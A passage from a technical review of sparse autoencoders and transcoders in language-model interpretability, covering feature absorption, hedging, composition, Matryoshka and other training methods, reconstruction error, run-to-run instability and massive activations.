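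Both trends fit the derivation. A wider dictionary has more latents for individual words, each of which can absorb a letter. Stronger sparsity pressure increases the gain from absorption.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in a larger comparison of seven SAE types with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, again mainly on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. Absorption fell as more latents were active per token and rose with dictionary size. It rose only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes. The standard ReLU SAE had the worst absorption scores.

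Tuning the number of active latents and the dictionary size therefore helps only up to a point. Allowing more active latents reduces absorption but makes the letter latents less precise. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) reports that making the dictionary smaller increases hedging, in which one latent mixes correlated features.

### MLP outputs and transcoders

All the language-model results so far come from dictionaries trained on the residual stream. The derivation doesn't depend on the source of the vectors, so the same pressure should exist for an MLP layer's output. It should also exist for transcoders, since they have the same penalty and also build their target as a sum of directions. But tying the weights is not a natural remedy for a transcoder, because its encoder weights apply to the layer's input while its decoder directions are in the output space.

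Paulo and colleagues provide direct measurements. They trained SAEs on MLP outputs and transcoders on the same layers, then ran the SAEBench absorption test. That test replaces ablation with a calculation that works at any layer. For each token, let $M$ be the main latents' total contribution along the probe direction and $A$ that of the other latents. If the main latents don't account for all of the letter information in the activation vector, the token's score is

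$$\frac{A}{A+M}.$$

For example, if the main latents contribute 1 and the others 3, the score is 0.75. Unlike the original rate, this score counts partial absorption and absorption by several latents together. But the standard settings count every latent with a positive contribution, however small, so small overlaps between the probe direction and latents unrelated to spelling can raise the score. A score of 40% doesn't mean that the main latents are inactive on 40% of words.

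The table gives the average over the tested layers, with the lowest and highest layer in brackets.

| Model | Layers tested | SAE on MLP output | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 160M | 6 | 32% (8–96) | 49% (16–83) | 41% (31–60) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4 | 30% (24–36) | not tested | 31% (19–53) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 45% (0–83) | not tested | 46% (5–75) |

Absorption, as this test measures it, clearly occurs in dictionaries for MLP layers, but it is much less clear whether transcoders have more or less of it than SAEs. The averages are almost equal in the two larger models, and which type scores higher depends on the layer. In the first layer of the Llama model, the SAE scored 81% and the skip transcoder 5%, but in the layer with index 14, the SAE scored 0.1% and the skip transcoder 52%. The error bars are often around 20 percentage points.

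Paulo and colleagues call these results noisy and conclude that transcoders can show as much absorption as SAEs. They had not expected transcoders to reduce absorption, since a transcoder differs from an SAE only in what the dictionary has to predict.

First letters may also be a poor test for some MLP layers. If a layer adds little spelling information to the residual stream, there is little reason to expect its dictionary to have a main latent for each letter, and the test would compare several weak contributions. A better test would use a general feature that the layer itself is known to compute.

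### Is the probe's direction the model's own unit?

Calling an inactive latent a failure assumes that it should have been active. Chanin and colleagues base this assumption on the probe, but a probe finds whatever direction best separates the classes that a person has chosen. The model might have no general unit for words beginning with S and instead store the spelling of "short" as part of its representation of that word. A single latent for both the word and its spelling would then describe the model correctly.

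Shi and colleagues rank a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence about features, below tests that intervene on the model and measure how its behaviour changes. Zhang and colleagues likewise allow that human concepts may not match the sets of inputs that activate latents.

They prove that a single ReLU latent can pick out a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates the concept's cases from everything else. A logistic regression probe also uses a flat boundary, and the probes detect first letters better than the latents do, so a latent with suitable encoder weights could have done better too. The shortfall therefore comes from how the SAE was trained, whether or not the first letter is a unit of the model.

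The ablation result for "short" is better evidence than the probe alone because it shows that later layers use the S component of that latent to answer the spelling question. But later layers could also do this if the model had stored the word and its first letter together, as long as they extracted the letter in the same way for every word. The prompt also asked for the first letter, so the result is weak evidence about whether the model treats the letter as a unit in ordinary text.

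Intervening on the probe direction itself could help decide whether the letter is a separate unit. Researchers could replace the S component with another letter's, both on words where the general latent is active and on words where it is inactive. If the letter is separate, the model should give the new letter in both cases and otherwise process the word as before. For an MLP layer, they could also check whether "short" and other S words share the neurons that add the S direction, much as Shafran and colleagues found neurons shared by all the weekdays. If each word used its own neurons, the case for a general unit in that layer would be much weaker.

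Another approach is to use a model whose units are known. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a transformer built so that each MLP output is the sum of a few known vectors, one for each active neuron. Learned dictionaries can then be compared with those vectors instead of with a probe. The average cosine similarity to the true vectors was 52.6% higher for a transcoder's directions than for an SAE's.

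Cosine similarity alone can't detect absorption, because the general latent's direction can match the true unit's exactly even if the latent fails to activate on some inputs where the unit is active. Researchers would also have to count how often a true unit is active while the matching latent is inactive and a narrower latent supplies the unit's direction.

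## Merged features and training methods meant to prevent these faults

A latent can also represent more than one feature. In composition, a single latent represents a combination of independent features, such as "red triangle". Larger dictionaries have more room for such latents. Hedging occurs when a dictionary is too small. A latent that mainly represents one feature also picks up part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own. No dictionary size avoids both faults, so researchers have tried changing the training method.

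### Composition

Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes along six perpendicular directions, each with strength 1 when present. A dictionary with one latent for each colour and shape reconstructs a blue square from two active latents, for an L1 norm of 2. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, uses only its "blue square" latent, with an activation of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. Both reconstructions are exact, but the sparsity penalty is lower for the dictionary of combinations. The "French recipes" latent arises in the same way.

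Composition can occur even when the features, such as colour and shape, are completely independent, whereas absorption typically requires one feature to imply another. Composition also affects editing, because someone who ablates the "blue square" latent to remove blue from the model's processing also removes the square and leaves blue circles unchanged.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for composition in eight SAEs of different sizes, trained on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Some latents in a larger dictionary had directions close to those of several latents in a smaller one. If the larger dictionary only split broad latents into narrower ones, each of its latents would resemble just one in the smaller dictionary.

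### Dictionaries trained on dictionaries

To break latents down further, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. They call this a meta-SAE and its units meta-latents. The first SAE had 49,152 latents, so the meta-SAE had 49,152 vectors to learn from. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. These are three of the decompositions, with descriptions based on a language model's explanations:

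| Latent in the first SAE | Meta-latents that rebuild its direction |
| --- | --- |
| Albert Einstein | words beginning with a capital E, science, fame, outer space, Germany, electricity |
| Rugby | Ireland, sport in general, sports leagues, words beginning with R |
| Android operating system | operating systems, mobile phones, cities in California |

The first-letter components are what absorption would produce.

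In a broader test, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching latent from five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from smaller SAEs and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. Large dictionaries therefore seem to contain many combinations of directions that small dictionaries represent separately.

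Leask and colleagues use these results to argue against the idea that an SAE could find "canonical" units, which would be unique, complete and atomic (impossible to break down further). Small dictionaries are incomplete. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", while one with 768 latents had nothing similar and reconstructed those inputs especially badly. Many latents in large dictionaries are not atomic. The researchers recommend trying several sizes and choosing whichever works best for the task. Uniqueness is also doubtful, since two training runs often produce different latents.

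The argument against atomicity is weaker than the examples suggest. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of the "Einstein" direction may be specific to Einstein. A later layer that retrieves facts about relativity must distinguish Einstein from other famous German scientists, and it may use the whole direction as one unit. The meta-SAE also has its own sparsity limit, which could distort the meta-latents in the same ways. Still, the experiment shows that the direction of a clearly labelled latent can contain several other recognisable concepts, and editing that latent could affect all of them.

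### Hedging

*Feature Hedging* examines the opposite problem. Chanin and colleagues consider two perpendicular features of strength 1 and an SAE with a single latent. Suppose the first feature occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with the second on 10%, and the second never occurs alone. One latent can't represent both features exactly, so ideally it would represent only the first.

Let the latent have the direction $u=\cos\theta\,d_1+\sin\theta\,d_2$, with the same vector as its encoder weights and no biases. Its average reconstruction error is

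$$0.3\,\sin^2\theta+0.1\,(1-\sin2\theta).$$

The clean latent has $\theta=0$ and an error of 0.1. The lowest error is about 0.07, at $\theta\approx17°$, where $u\approx0.96\,d_1+0.29\,d_2$. Tilting the latent slightly worsens the reconstruction when only the first feature is present, but improves it by more when both are present.

The reconstruction term causes this result, not the sparsity term. The tilted latent is active on exactly the same inputs as the clean one, and its average L1 norm is slightly higher (0.412 instead of 0.400). In the earlier derivation of absorption, the clean and absorbed dictionaries both reconstructed every input perfectly, so only the sparsity term could separate them. Here perfect reconstruction is impossible, and the tilted latent gives a lower reconstruction error. Tying the encoder to the decoder removed absorption in toy experiments, but it doesn't prevent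 hedging, because the calculation already assumes tied weights.

Chanin and colleagues also trained single-latent SAEs on artificial data in which the first feature appeared in 25% of inputs. They varied how often the second feature appeared with it.

| Second feature present when the first is present | Second feature present when the first is absent | What the latent learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
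| 20% | 20% | The first feature only |
| 20% | 0% | The first feature, plus about a quarter as much of the second |
| 20% | 10% | A mixture under a weak L1 penalty, the first feature only under a strong one |
| 10% | 20% | The first feature *minus* some of the second |

Hedging therefore requires only that the features be correlated, positively or negatively. A strong penalty helped in the third case because a mixed latent is also active when the second feature occurs alone, which increases the penalty. It didn't help in the last case, where the negative component doesn't make the latent active more often. An SAE with two latents recovered both features when they were merely correlated. When the features form a strict hierarchy, however, adding a second latent replaces hedging with absorption.

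Both conditions for hedging probably hold in language models. Even very large dictionaries seem to miss features, and most features are correlated with some others. To measure hedging, the researchers trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, added 64 latents to each and continued training. If an old latent's direction had included a component of a missing feature, it should lose that component once the feature gets its own latent. They measured how much of the change in the old directions lay along the new latents, subtracted the figure for random directions, and compared the result with that for a copy of the SAE given the same extra training but no new latents.

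By this measure, hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as the dictionary grew but was still above zero at 65,536 latents. The trend is more convincing than the small amounts left in the largest dictionaries, because random directions are a weak control. Trained latents tend to lie where the activations vary most, and ordinary drift in the old latents probably does too, so the measure could count some of that drift as hedging.

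The researchers also added one latent to an SAE with 8,192, and the new latent responded to links to style sheets (CSS) in web pages. The old latent that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use for these links, among other things. Chanin and colleagues suspect that hedging is one reason SAE latents detect concepts less well than ordinary probes, though they didn't test this directly.

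### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, are the best-known attempt to keep general latents intact in a large dictionary. Their latents have a fixed order, and the first few thousand must be able to reconstruct the activation vector without the rest. In the main experiments of *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, the nested dictionaries consist of the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. Each training step works as follows:

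1. Compute all 65,536 activations and apply the sparsity rule, which keeps the largest ones across the batch.
2. Reconstruct each vector from the first 2,048 latents only, and record the squared error.
3. Add the contributions of the next 4,096 latents and record the error again. Repeat until all five dictionaries have an error.
4. Add up the five errors and adjust the weights to reduce the total.

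With $\hat h_m$ as the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the loss is

$$\sum_{m}\|h-\hat h_m\|^2,\qquad \hat h_m=c+\sum_{j\le m}z_j\,\hat d_j ,$$

plus a standard term that revives inactive latents.

This penalizes absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the general latent, and a later group contains the specific latent that could absorb it. On the joint input $d_1+d_2$, the smallest dictionary has an error of 1 if the general latent is active, because $d_2$ is missing, and an error of 2 if the general latent is inactive. The specific latent can't reduce that error because the smallest dictionary doesn't include it.

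The paper compares Matryoshka SAEs with ordinary ones that use the same sparsity rule, on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. With 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka SAE reduced the absorption score from 0.49 to 0.05 and the number of latents needed for each first letter from three to one. Its reconstruction explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for the ordinary SAE, and training took about 50% longer. Composition also decreased, meaning that the latents shared less with each other. A meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka directions and 55% in the ordinary ones.

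The paper also reports large gains in concept erasure on two tests from SAEBench. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as a dataset in which nearly all the nurses are women. Researchers ablate the latents for gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising the profession. In targeted probe perturbation, they ablate the latents for one class and check whether only that class's classifier gets worse.

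Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench by rescoring the same SAE with different random seeds, comparing scores with the ground truth on synthetic data, and checking whether scores could distinguish SAEs at different stages of training. Both erasure tests failed more than one of these checks at their standard settings, and Chanin concludes that nobody should use them to evaluate SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs may still be better for erasing concepts, but their gains on these tests don't establish it.

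They also had no clear advantage in models trained only on chess or Othello, where researchers know many of the relevant features from the rules. They performed about as well as other SAEs when few latents were active, and somewhat worse when many were.

Matryoshka training reduces absorption but creates pressure towards hedging in the general latents it is meant to protect. In the example above, if the smallest dictionary has only the general latent, that dictionary's error is lowest when the latent tilts towards $d_2$. A Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 latents contains one with 2,048, a size at which Chanin and colleagues found a lot of hedging in ordinary SAEs.

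Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones. An ordinary SAE learned to subtract the specific features from the general latent's encoder, which is absorption. When only the inner loss trained the general latent, the SAE added them instead, which is hedging. With an inner loss weight of 0.25, the two effects roughly cancelled, and the SAE learned all four features almost perfectly.

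In five-level SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, giving each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one worked better than equal weights or an ordinary SAE on splitting and on detecting concepts with a few latents, and absorption stayed low. This was only a partial fix. A single weight can't always balance the two effects for every feature, since features differ in how often they occur together.

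Most of this evidence comes from the residual stream. The Matryoshka paper also describes ordinary SAEs with 30 to 10,000 latents for a small story-writing model, including some trained on its MLP outputs. Broad latents broke up as the dictionaries grew. For example, a latent for female words stopped responding to "Lily" once "Lily" had its own latent. But the benchmark comparisons don't cover MLP outputs. The Matryoshka method could also be used there or in a transcoder, where the first group of latents would by itself have to predict the layer's output.

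### Three proposals from 2026

The Matryoshka loss encourages general latents to stay active but doesn't force them to. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) adds a strict constraint. Each latent has at most one parent, and its activation is set to zero whenever the parent is inactive. For example, if the latent for S is the parent of the latent for "short", the "short" latent can be active only when the S latent has a nonzero activation. The loss sums the reconstruction errors after each level of the tree, much as in a Matryoshka SAE, and adds a term at each level for inactive latents. During training, the method also moves inactive children to parents that have a high loss.

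Cao and colleagues compared 24,000-latent dictionaries at layer 5 of GPT-2 small. Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, slightly worse on composition, and better on reconstruction. They also contained more pairs in which the parent and child shared a meaning. The researchers had noticed that two latents can be active together without sharing a meaning. For example, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" had a child that responded to "Republican" and "Democrat", because the parent was weakly active on those words. Their stricter test requires the directions of both latents to match a probe for the child's cases. However, they designed the training to satisfy this test, so the test favours their method.

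The main drawback is that many latents are never active. The tree is also restrictive, because an "Einstein" latent could be a child of "scientist" or of "German", but not both.

Cross-sample consistency regularization works on an ordinary SAE and needs no hierarchy. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, observe that the usual sparsity rules look at inputs separately or only count activations, so they ignore whether the same latent handles the same feature every time. Their method finds, for each latent $i$, the latent $j$ with the most similar direction. It then adds this term to the loss, averaged over all latents:

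$$\rho_{ij}^2\,\big(\|z_i\|+\|z_j\|\big).$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, with negative values set to zero, and $\|z_i\|$ is the square root of the sum of latent $i$'s squared activations across a batch. Suppose five inputs contain only the general feature and a sixth contains both features. The total L1 norm is 7 for the clean dictionary and 6.41 for the absorbed one, so an L1 penalty favours absorption. The sum of the two batch norms is lower for the clean dictionary, at $\sqrt6+1\approx3.45$ compared with $\sqrt5+\sqrt2\approx3.65$. That sum can still favour slight absorption, but the factor $\rho_{ij}^2$ makes the whole term zero when the directions are perpendicular.

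The table shows averages over five training runs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and about 100 active per token.

| Method | Absorption score | Average similarity to the closest other latent | Preservation of the model's output (1 is perfect) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary SAE | 0.191 | 0.333 | 0.962 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.036 | 0.187 | 0.960 |
| Ordinary SAE with the consistency term | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.963 |

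The new term removes about two thirds of the absorption without worsening the reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs still have less absorption, and they preserve the output only very slightly less well. The low similarity is weak evidence of less composition, because the loss penalises similarity directly. The method adds little computation because it searches for similar latents only every fifth step and within random subsets of the dictionary. The share of permanently inactive latents rises from 0.06% to 0.9%.

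Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the term may suppress distinct features with similar directions. This could be a serious problem for features such as the days of the week, which seem to share a real component in the model.

In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) leave the Matryoshka loss unchanged and try to find general latents worth keeping. They train a Matryoshka SAE and score the latents in its smallest dictionary by their estimated effect on the language model's loss. The score is each latent's activation times the gradient of that loss along the latent's direction. They keep the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total score, freeze those latents' encoder weights, reset everything else and train again. After seven rounds, 197 latents had appeared in both of the last two sets. New SAEs start with these latents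 as a fixed core, and the main version exempts the core from the sparsity limit.

The selected latents seem to be useful. When the researchers gave the core random encoder weights instead, its latents almost stopped activating during training, whereas the selected ones remained in use. The new SAEs had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs and did better on a test of changing one attribute, such as a city's country, without changing others. However, automated interpretability scores dropped sharply in the SAEs with the fewest active latents. Finding the core also takes seven additional training runs, although the researchers can then reuse it.

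Of the three proposals, only this one uses the language model's loss to decide which latents matter, which gives it some protection against latents that only help reconstruction. But the estimate is only a first-order approximation, and a latent can have a large effect on the output while mixing several features. In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small's hidden states and the other two teams trained on the residual stream, so none of the three used an MLP dictionary.

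## Reconstruction error and computations the dictionary misdescribes

Every sparse dictionary fails to reconstruct part of its target activations. Even where the reconstruction is accurate, the latents may divide a layer's computation into steps that the model doesn't perform. Larger dictionaries usually have lower reconstruction error, but they don't reliably describe the computation more accurately, and larger transcoders may describe it less accurately.

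### How much damage "loss recovered" hides

Researchers often report the effect of reconstruction error as a percentage of "loss recovered". They measure the model's loss $L$ as normal, its loss $L_{\text{SAE}}$ with the reconstruction in place of the activation, and its loss $L_0$ with the activation deleted. Loss recovered is

$$1-\frac{L_{\text{SAE}}-L}{L_0-L}.$$

Bricken and colleagues reported figures of this kind, 79% and 94.5%, for their one-layer model. The measure's weakness is its denominator, the increase in loss caused by deletion. Deleting the whole residual stream halfway through a model destroys nearly everything the model can do, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. GPT-2 would probably recover most of GPT-4's loss by this measure. If deletion raises the loss from 2 to 13, an SAE that raises it from 2 to 3 still recovers 91%, although a language model with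 a loss of 3 is far worse than one with a loss of 2.

A more demanding measure is equivalent training compute, meaning the computing power needed to train an ordinary model to the same loss as the model with the SAE inserted. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small rise in loss can cancel most of the benefit of a long training run. Suppose a family of models follows the curve

$$L(C)=1.7+0.3\left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.15},$$

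where $C_0$ is the compute spent on the model under study, which has a loss of 2. If an SAE raises that loss to 2.12, it recovers 98.9% relative to a deletion loss of 13. But a model trained from scratch would reach 2.12 with only about 11% of the compute.

The best-known figure for the effect of reconstruction error comes from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations at one place in the model with the reconstruction from a 16-million-latent SAE, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of its compute. Tracing a computation through several layers requires several dictionaries, each with its own reconstruction error.

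Equivalent compute is also a flawed measure. It requires a scaling curve, which is hard to establish for most models, and it doesn't show how the model got worse. A model with an SAE inserted might lose a few abilities completely and keep the rest, in which case it would not resemble a smaller model. Testing the damaged model on particular tasks would show this, but few researchers do so.

A dictionary with a large compute penalty can still be useful, since some of its latents may be right even if many others are missing. A dictionary can also have zero penalty without explaining anything, because a layer's own neurons reconstruct its activations perfectly. Reconstruction therefore has to be judged together with sparsity and interpretability.

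Deleting one MLP layer's output usually does much less harm than deleting the residual stream, so the same increase in loss gives a lower loss-recovered score. The dictionary can still fail to reconstruct a large share of the output vector. Ameisen and colleagues report an average error of about 11.5% for their largest cross-layer transcoder on the 18-layer model, with 88 latents active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger Anthropic model, the error was 21.7% with 235 active latents.

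### Are the errors worse than random noise?

Two errors of the same size can change a model's predictions by very different amounts. Gurnee tested this in 2024, in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, using SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small. Gurnee replaced each activation vector either with its SAE reconstruction or with a random vector at the same distance from the original, then used KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions changed. KL divergence compares two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are identical.

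The SAE reconstructions moved the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as far as the random vectors did, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on the output of attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee did not run the main experiments on MLP layers.

Shrinkage doesn't explain the gap in the residual stream. When Gurnee rescaled the original vector to the reconstruction's length, the predictions hardly changed. Errors adding up across tokens don't explain it either, because the gap remained when Gurnee replaced the vector at a single token. Many reconstructions damaged the predictions about as much as the 500 random vectors tried for the same token, but others did far more damage.

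Gurnee suggested that random vectors might be too easy a comparison. If a model's activations mostly stay within 500 of 1,000 dimensions, about half of a random error falls in dimensions that the model may ignore. A reader of the post argued that the result could be a good sign for SAEs, because later layers respond to particular directions and may ignore small changes along them. A random error is spread thinly over all directions, while a dictionary with the right directions but slightly wrong activations concentrates its error on a few that matter. Gurnee replied that, if so, nearly every SAE error should stand out from the random ones, which was not the case.

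Later work supports the milder reading. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) reproduced the original gap, then used random errors that follow the natural variation of the model's activations. With these errors, the gap mostly shrank and nearly disappeared at layer 6, though its size still varied a lot between layers. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) gradually moved one activation towards another and recorded where the model's output began to change sharply. Moving towards a real activation or its SAE reconstruction gave almost the same result, with a small systematic shift. SAE errors are therefore not random, but calling them "pathological" now seems too strong.

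Engels, Smith and Tegmark found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that a linear function of the original activation predicts much of an SAE's reconstruction error. They split the error into this predictable part and a nonlinear remainder, and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on the remainder had a higher reconstruction error and less interpretable latents. They suggest that the remainder contains fewer unlearned features than the predictable part. If so, enlarging the dictionary may do little to reduce the remainder.

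### Concepts too rare for a latent

Some features are missing from the dictionary because they are rare. Training favors latents that reduce the average loss, and a latent for a feature present on one token in a billion would reduce it by almost nothing. Such a feature would appear about eight times in a training set of 8 billion vectors.

Covering rarer features also requires a much larger dictionary. If concepts are distributed roughly like words, the thousandth most common concept is a thousand times rarer than the most common one. A dictionary would then need ten times as many latents to include concepts ten times rarer than the rarest it now covers.

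When Ameisen and colleagues trace a prompt, they represent whatever the transcoder fails to rebuild as "error nodes", which affect later latents but have no explanation of their own. In one example, they used scrambled capitals and misspelled words to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing malware, and the model refused. They couldn't trace where the refusal came from because almost everything active on the scrambled words was an error node. Inputs like this one, which are unlike ordinary training text, are often the ones that people most want to explain.

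### Features that need several dimensions

A larger dictionary doesn't solve the problem of features that aren't single directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) reports that the circle of weekdays from the earlier example exists in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as does a circle for the months of the year. It also shows that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for sums like "two days after Monday".

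A circle makes these sums easy. If day $k$ lies at the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right),$$

then adding two days means rotating the point by two sevenths of a turn, whatever the starting day.

An SAE can reconstruct the points for the seven days of the week with seven latents, one pointing at each day, so that each day activates a single latent. Any point in between takes two neighbouring latents. But the list of active latents doesn't show the order of the days or the rotation. That information is in the angles between the latents' directions, which people rarely look at when they read latents one by one.

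Features with many dimensions can use up a dictionary's limited number of active latents. Gurnee points out that GPT-2 small represents a token's position in the text with about 20 dimensions, so reconstructing position accurately would take about 20 active latents on its own.

### The same data, different latents

The circle also has more than one good dictionary. If the points are spread evenly around it, seven evenly spaced latents work equally well wherever the first one points, and the SAE's random starting weights may determine which set it learns. If this happens often, two training runs should learn different latents even when their reconstructions match.

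Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how many latents two SAEs share when only the random seed for their starting weights differs. They trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then paired the latents one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

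By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training more SAEs increased the share of latents with a match only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE still had no match in any of the other eight.

Larger dictionaries and more active latents per token reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. The unmatched latents were harder to explain on average, but some had very good explanations. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 for detection. Such clear labels suggest that any single dictionary misses some recognisable patterns, but they are limited evidence because SAEs also find easily labelled latents in random transformers.

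The disagreement may be less serious than it looks from these percentages. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappears. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing a random sample of the unstable ones barely affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower frequency. The individual unstable directions changed from run to run, but together they spanned much the same subspace. One would expect this from features like the circle, where each SAE covers the same region with different latents.

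Paulo and Belrose conclude that people should treat an SAE as one useful way of dividing up activations, not as a complete list of the model's features. That seems right. Finding the same latent in every run doesn't show that it is one of the model's features, because the sparsity penalty favours absorption and composition each time.

### Massive activations

In many models, one direction distorts both the measured error and the choice of latents to study. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trace the problem to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions of the residual stream at a few token positions. Early MLP layers produce them, and attention heads use them to place attention on tokens that carry little information. Their results come from SAEs trained on the residual stream at the output of the middle block in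 each of ten models, not on MLP outputs.

In those middle blocks, 70 to 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction, the first principal component. An SAE that gets this direction right will report an excellent score even if it does badly on everything else. If the direction holds a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside that direction}}{\text{unexplained share overall}}\approx\frac{1}{1-w}.$$

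For Qwen 2.5 7B, $w$ is about 0.9989 and the ratio is about 890. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained.

Latents with no meaning of their own also form around this direction. Let $v$ be the main direction and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it. A TopK SAE can reconstruct $3v$ with one latent along $v$, or with two latents along $(v+u)/\sqrt2$ and $(v-u)/\sqrt2$, each with an activation of about 2.12, whose $u$ components cancel. The TopK loss is the same for both as long as $k$ allows two latents, so the random initialization can determine which $u$ the SAE uses. An L1 penalty would favour the single latent, because its activation is 3, while the activations of the pair sum to about 4.24.

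Ablating one of the pair leaves $1.5v\pm1.5u$, which includes a large component along $u$ that was never in the activation. The model's predictions get much worse, which makes the latent look very important. Delisle and Tan found that in GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents with the largest ablation effects had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Such latents make up only about 1% of a dictionary, which may be why Gerasimov and colleagues, who removed random samples, did not see the same effect.

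Delisle and Tan's remedy is to subtract the component along $v$ before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that recur rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the remedy also cut the error outside the main direction by a third and the damage to the model's predictions by 44%, though the gains in other models were much smaller. For an existing SAE, one can instead exclude from the ranking any latent whose squared cosine similarity with $v$ is 0.01 or more. Neither remedy makes the whole dictionary reproducible, since the share of all latents that recur stayed between 44% and 68%.

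Delisle and Tan then tested whether a better ranking gives better latents for editing. They used sentences in which the model has to choose between "is" and "are". They selected five latents from each top 50 and copied those latents' activations from a version of the sentence with the subject changed from singular to plural or the reverse. An edit succeeded if the model switched its verb, and if copying from a version where only some other noun had changed did not change the verb. The table gives the average success rate over three seeds.

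| Model | Original top 50 | Top 50 after leaving out latents along the main direction | Top 50 of an SAE trained without the main direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia 160M | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

The original ranking was clearly useless for this purpose in four of the five models, and correcting it helped in three. But most edits still failed outside Gemma. In Gemma, the main direction is less dominant and the correction made no difference. Doubling the size of the edit raised success with the corrected ranking to 49% in GPT-2 and 73% in Pythia 1.4B. On a similar test with Alice-and-Bob sentences, the best success rate was 12% in GPT-2 and below 4% in every other model.

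It is uncertain how far this applies to MLP dictionaries. The early layers that write the massive activations are the most likely to have the problem. Removing the main direction from the output of one early MLP layer in Qwen 2.5 7B raised the model's loss from 2.6 to 10.1, so a dictionary for that layer has to reconstruct this direction accurately, and its variance explained could be just as misleading. Excluding the main direction barely changes the unexplained share of variance for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, but typically doubles it for Gemma Scope 2.

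### Addition as a lookup table

*Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, a preliminary Anthropic report by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, argues that transcoders "shatter" a model's computation into a very large number of narrow pieces. Its main example is addition.

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". Addition is unusually easy to check, because the researchers could record each latent's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found separate, parallel paths. One estimates the answer at around 92. Another computes its last digit. In this path, latents for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a latent that responds only when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. That latent promotes answers ending in 5. Later latents combine the paths to give 95.

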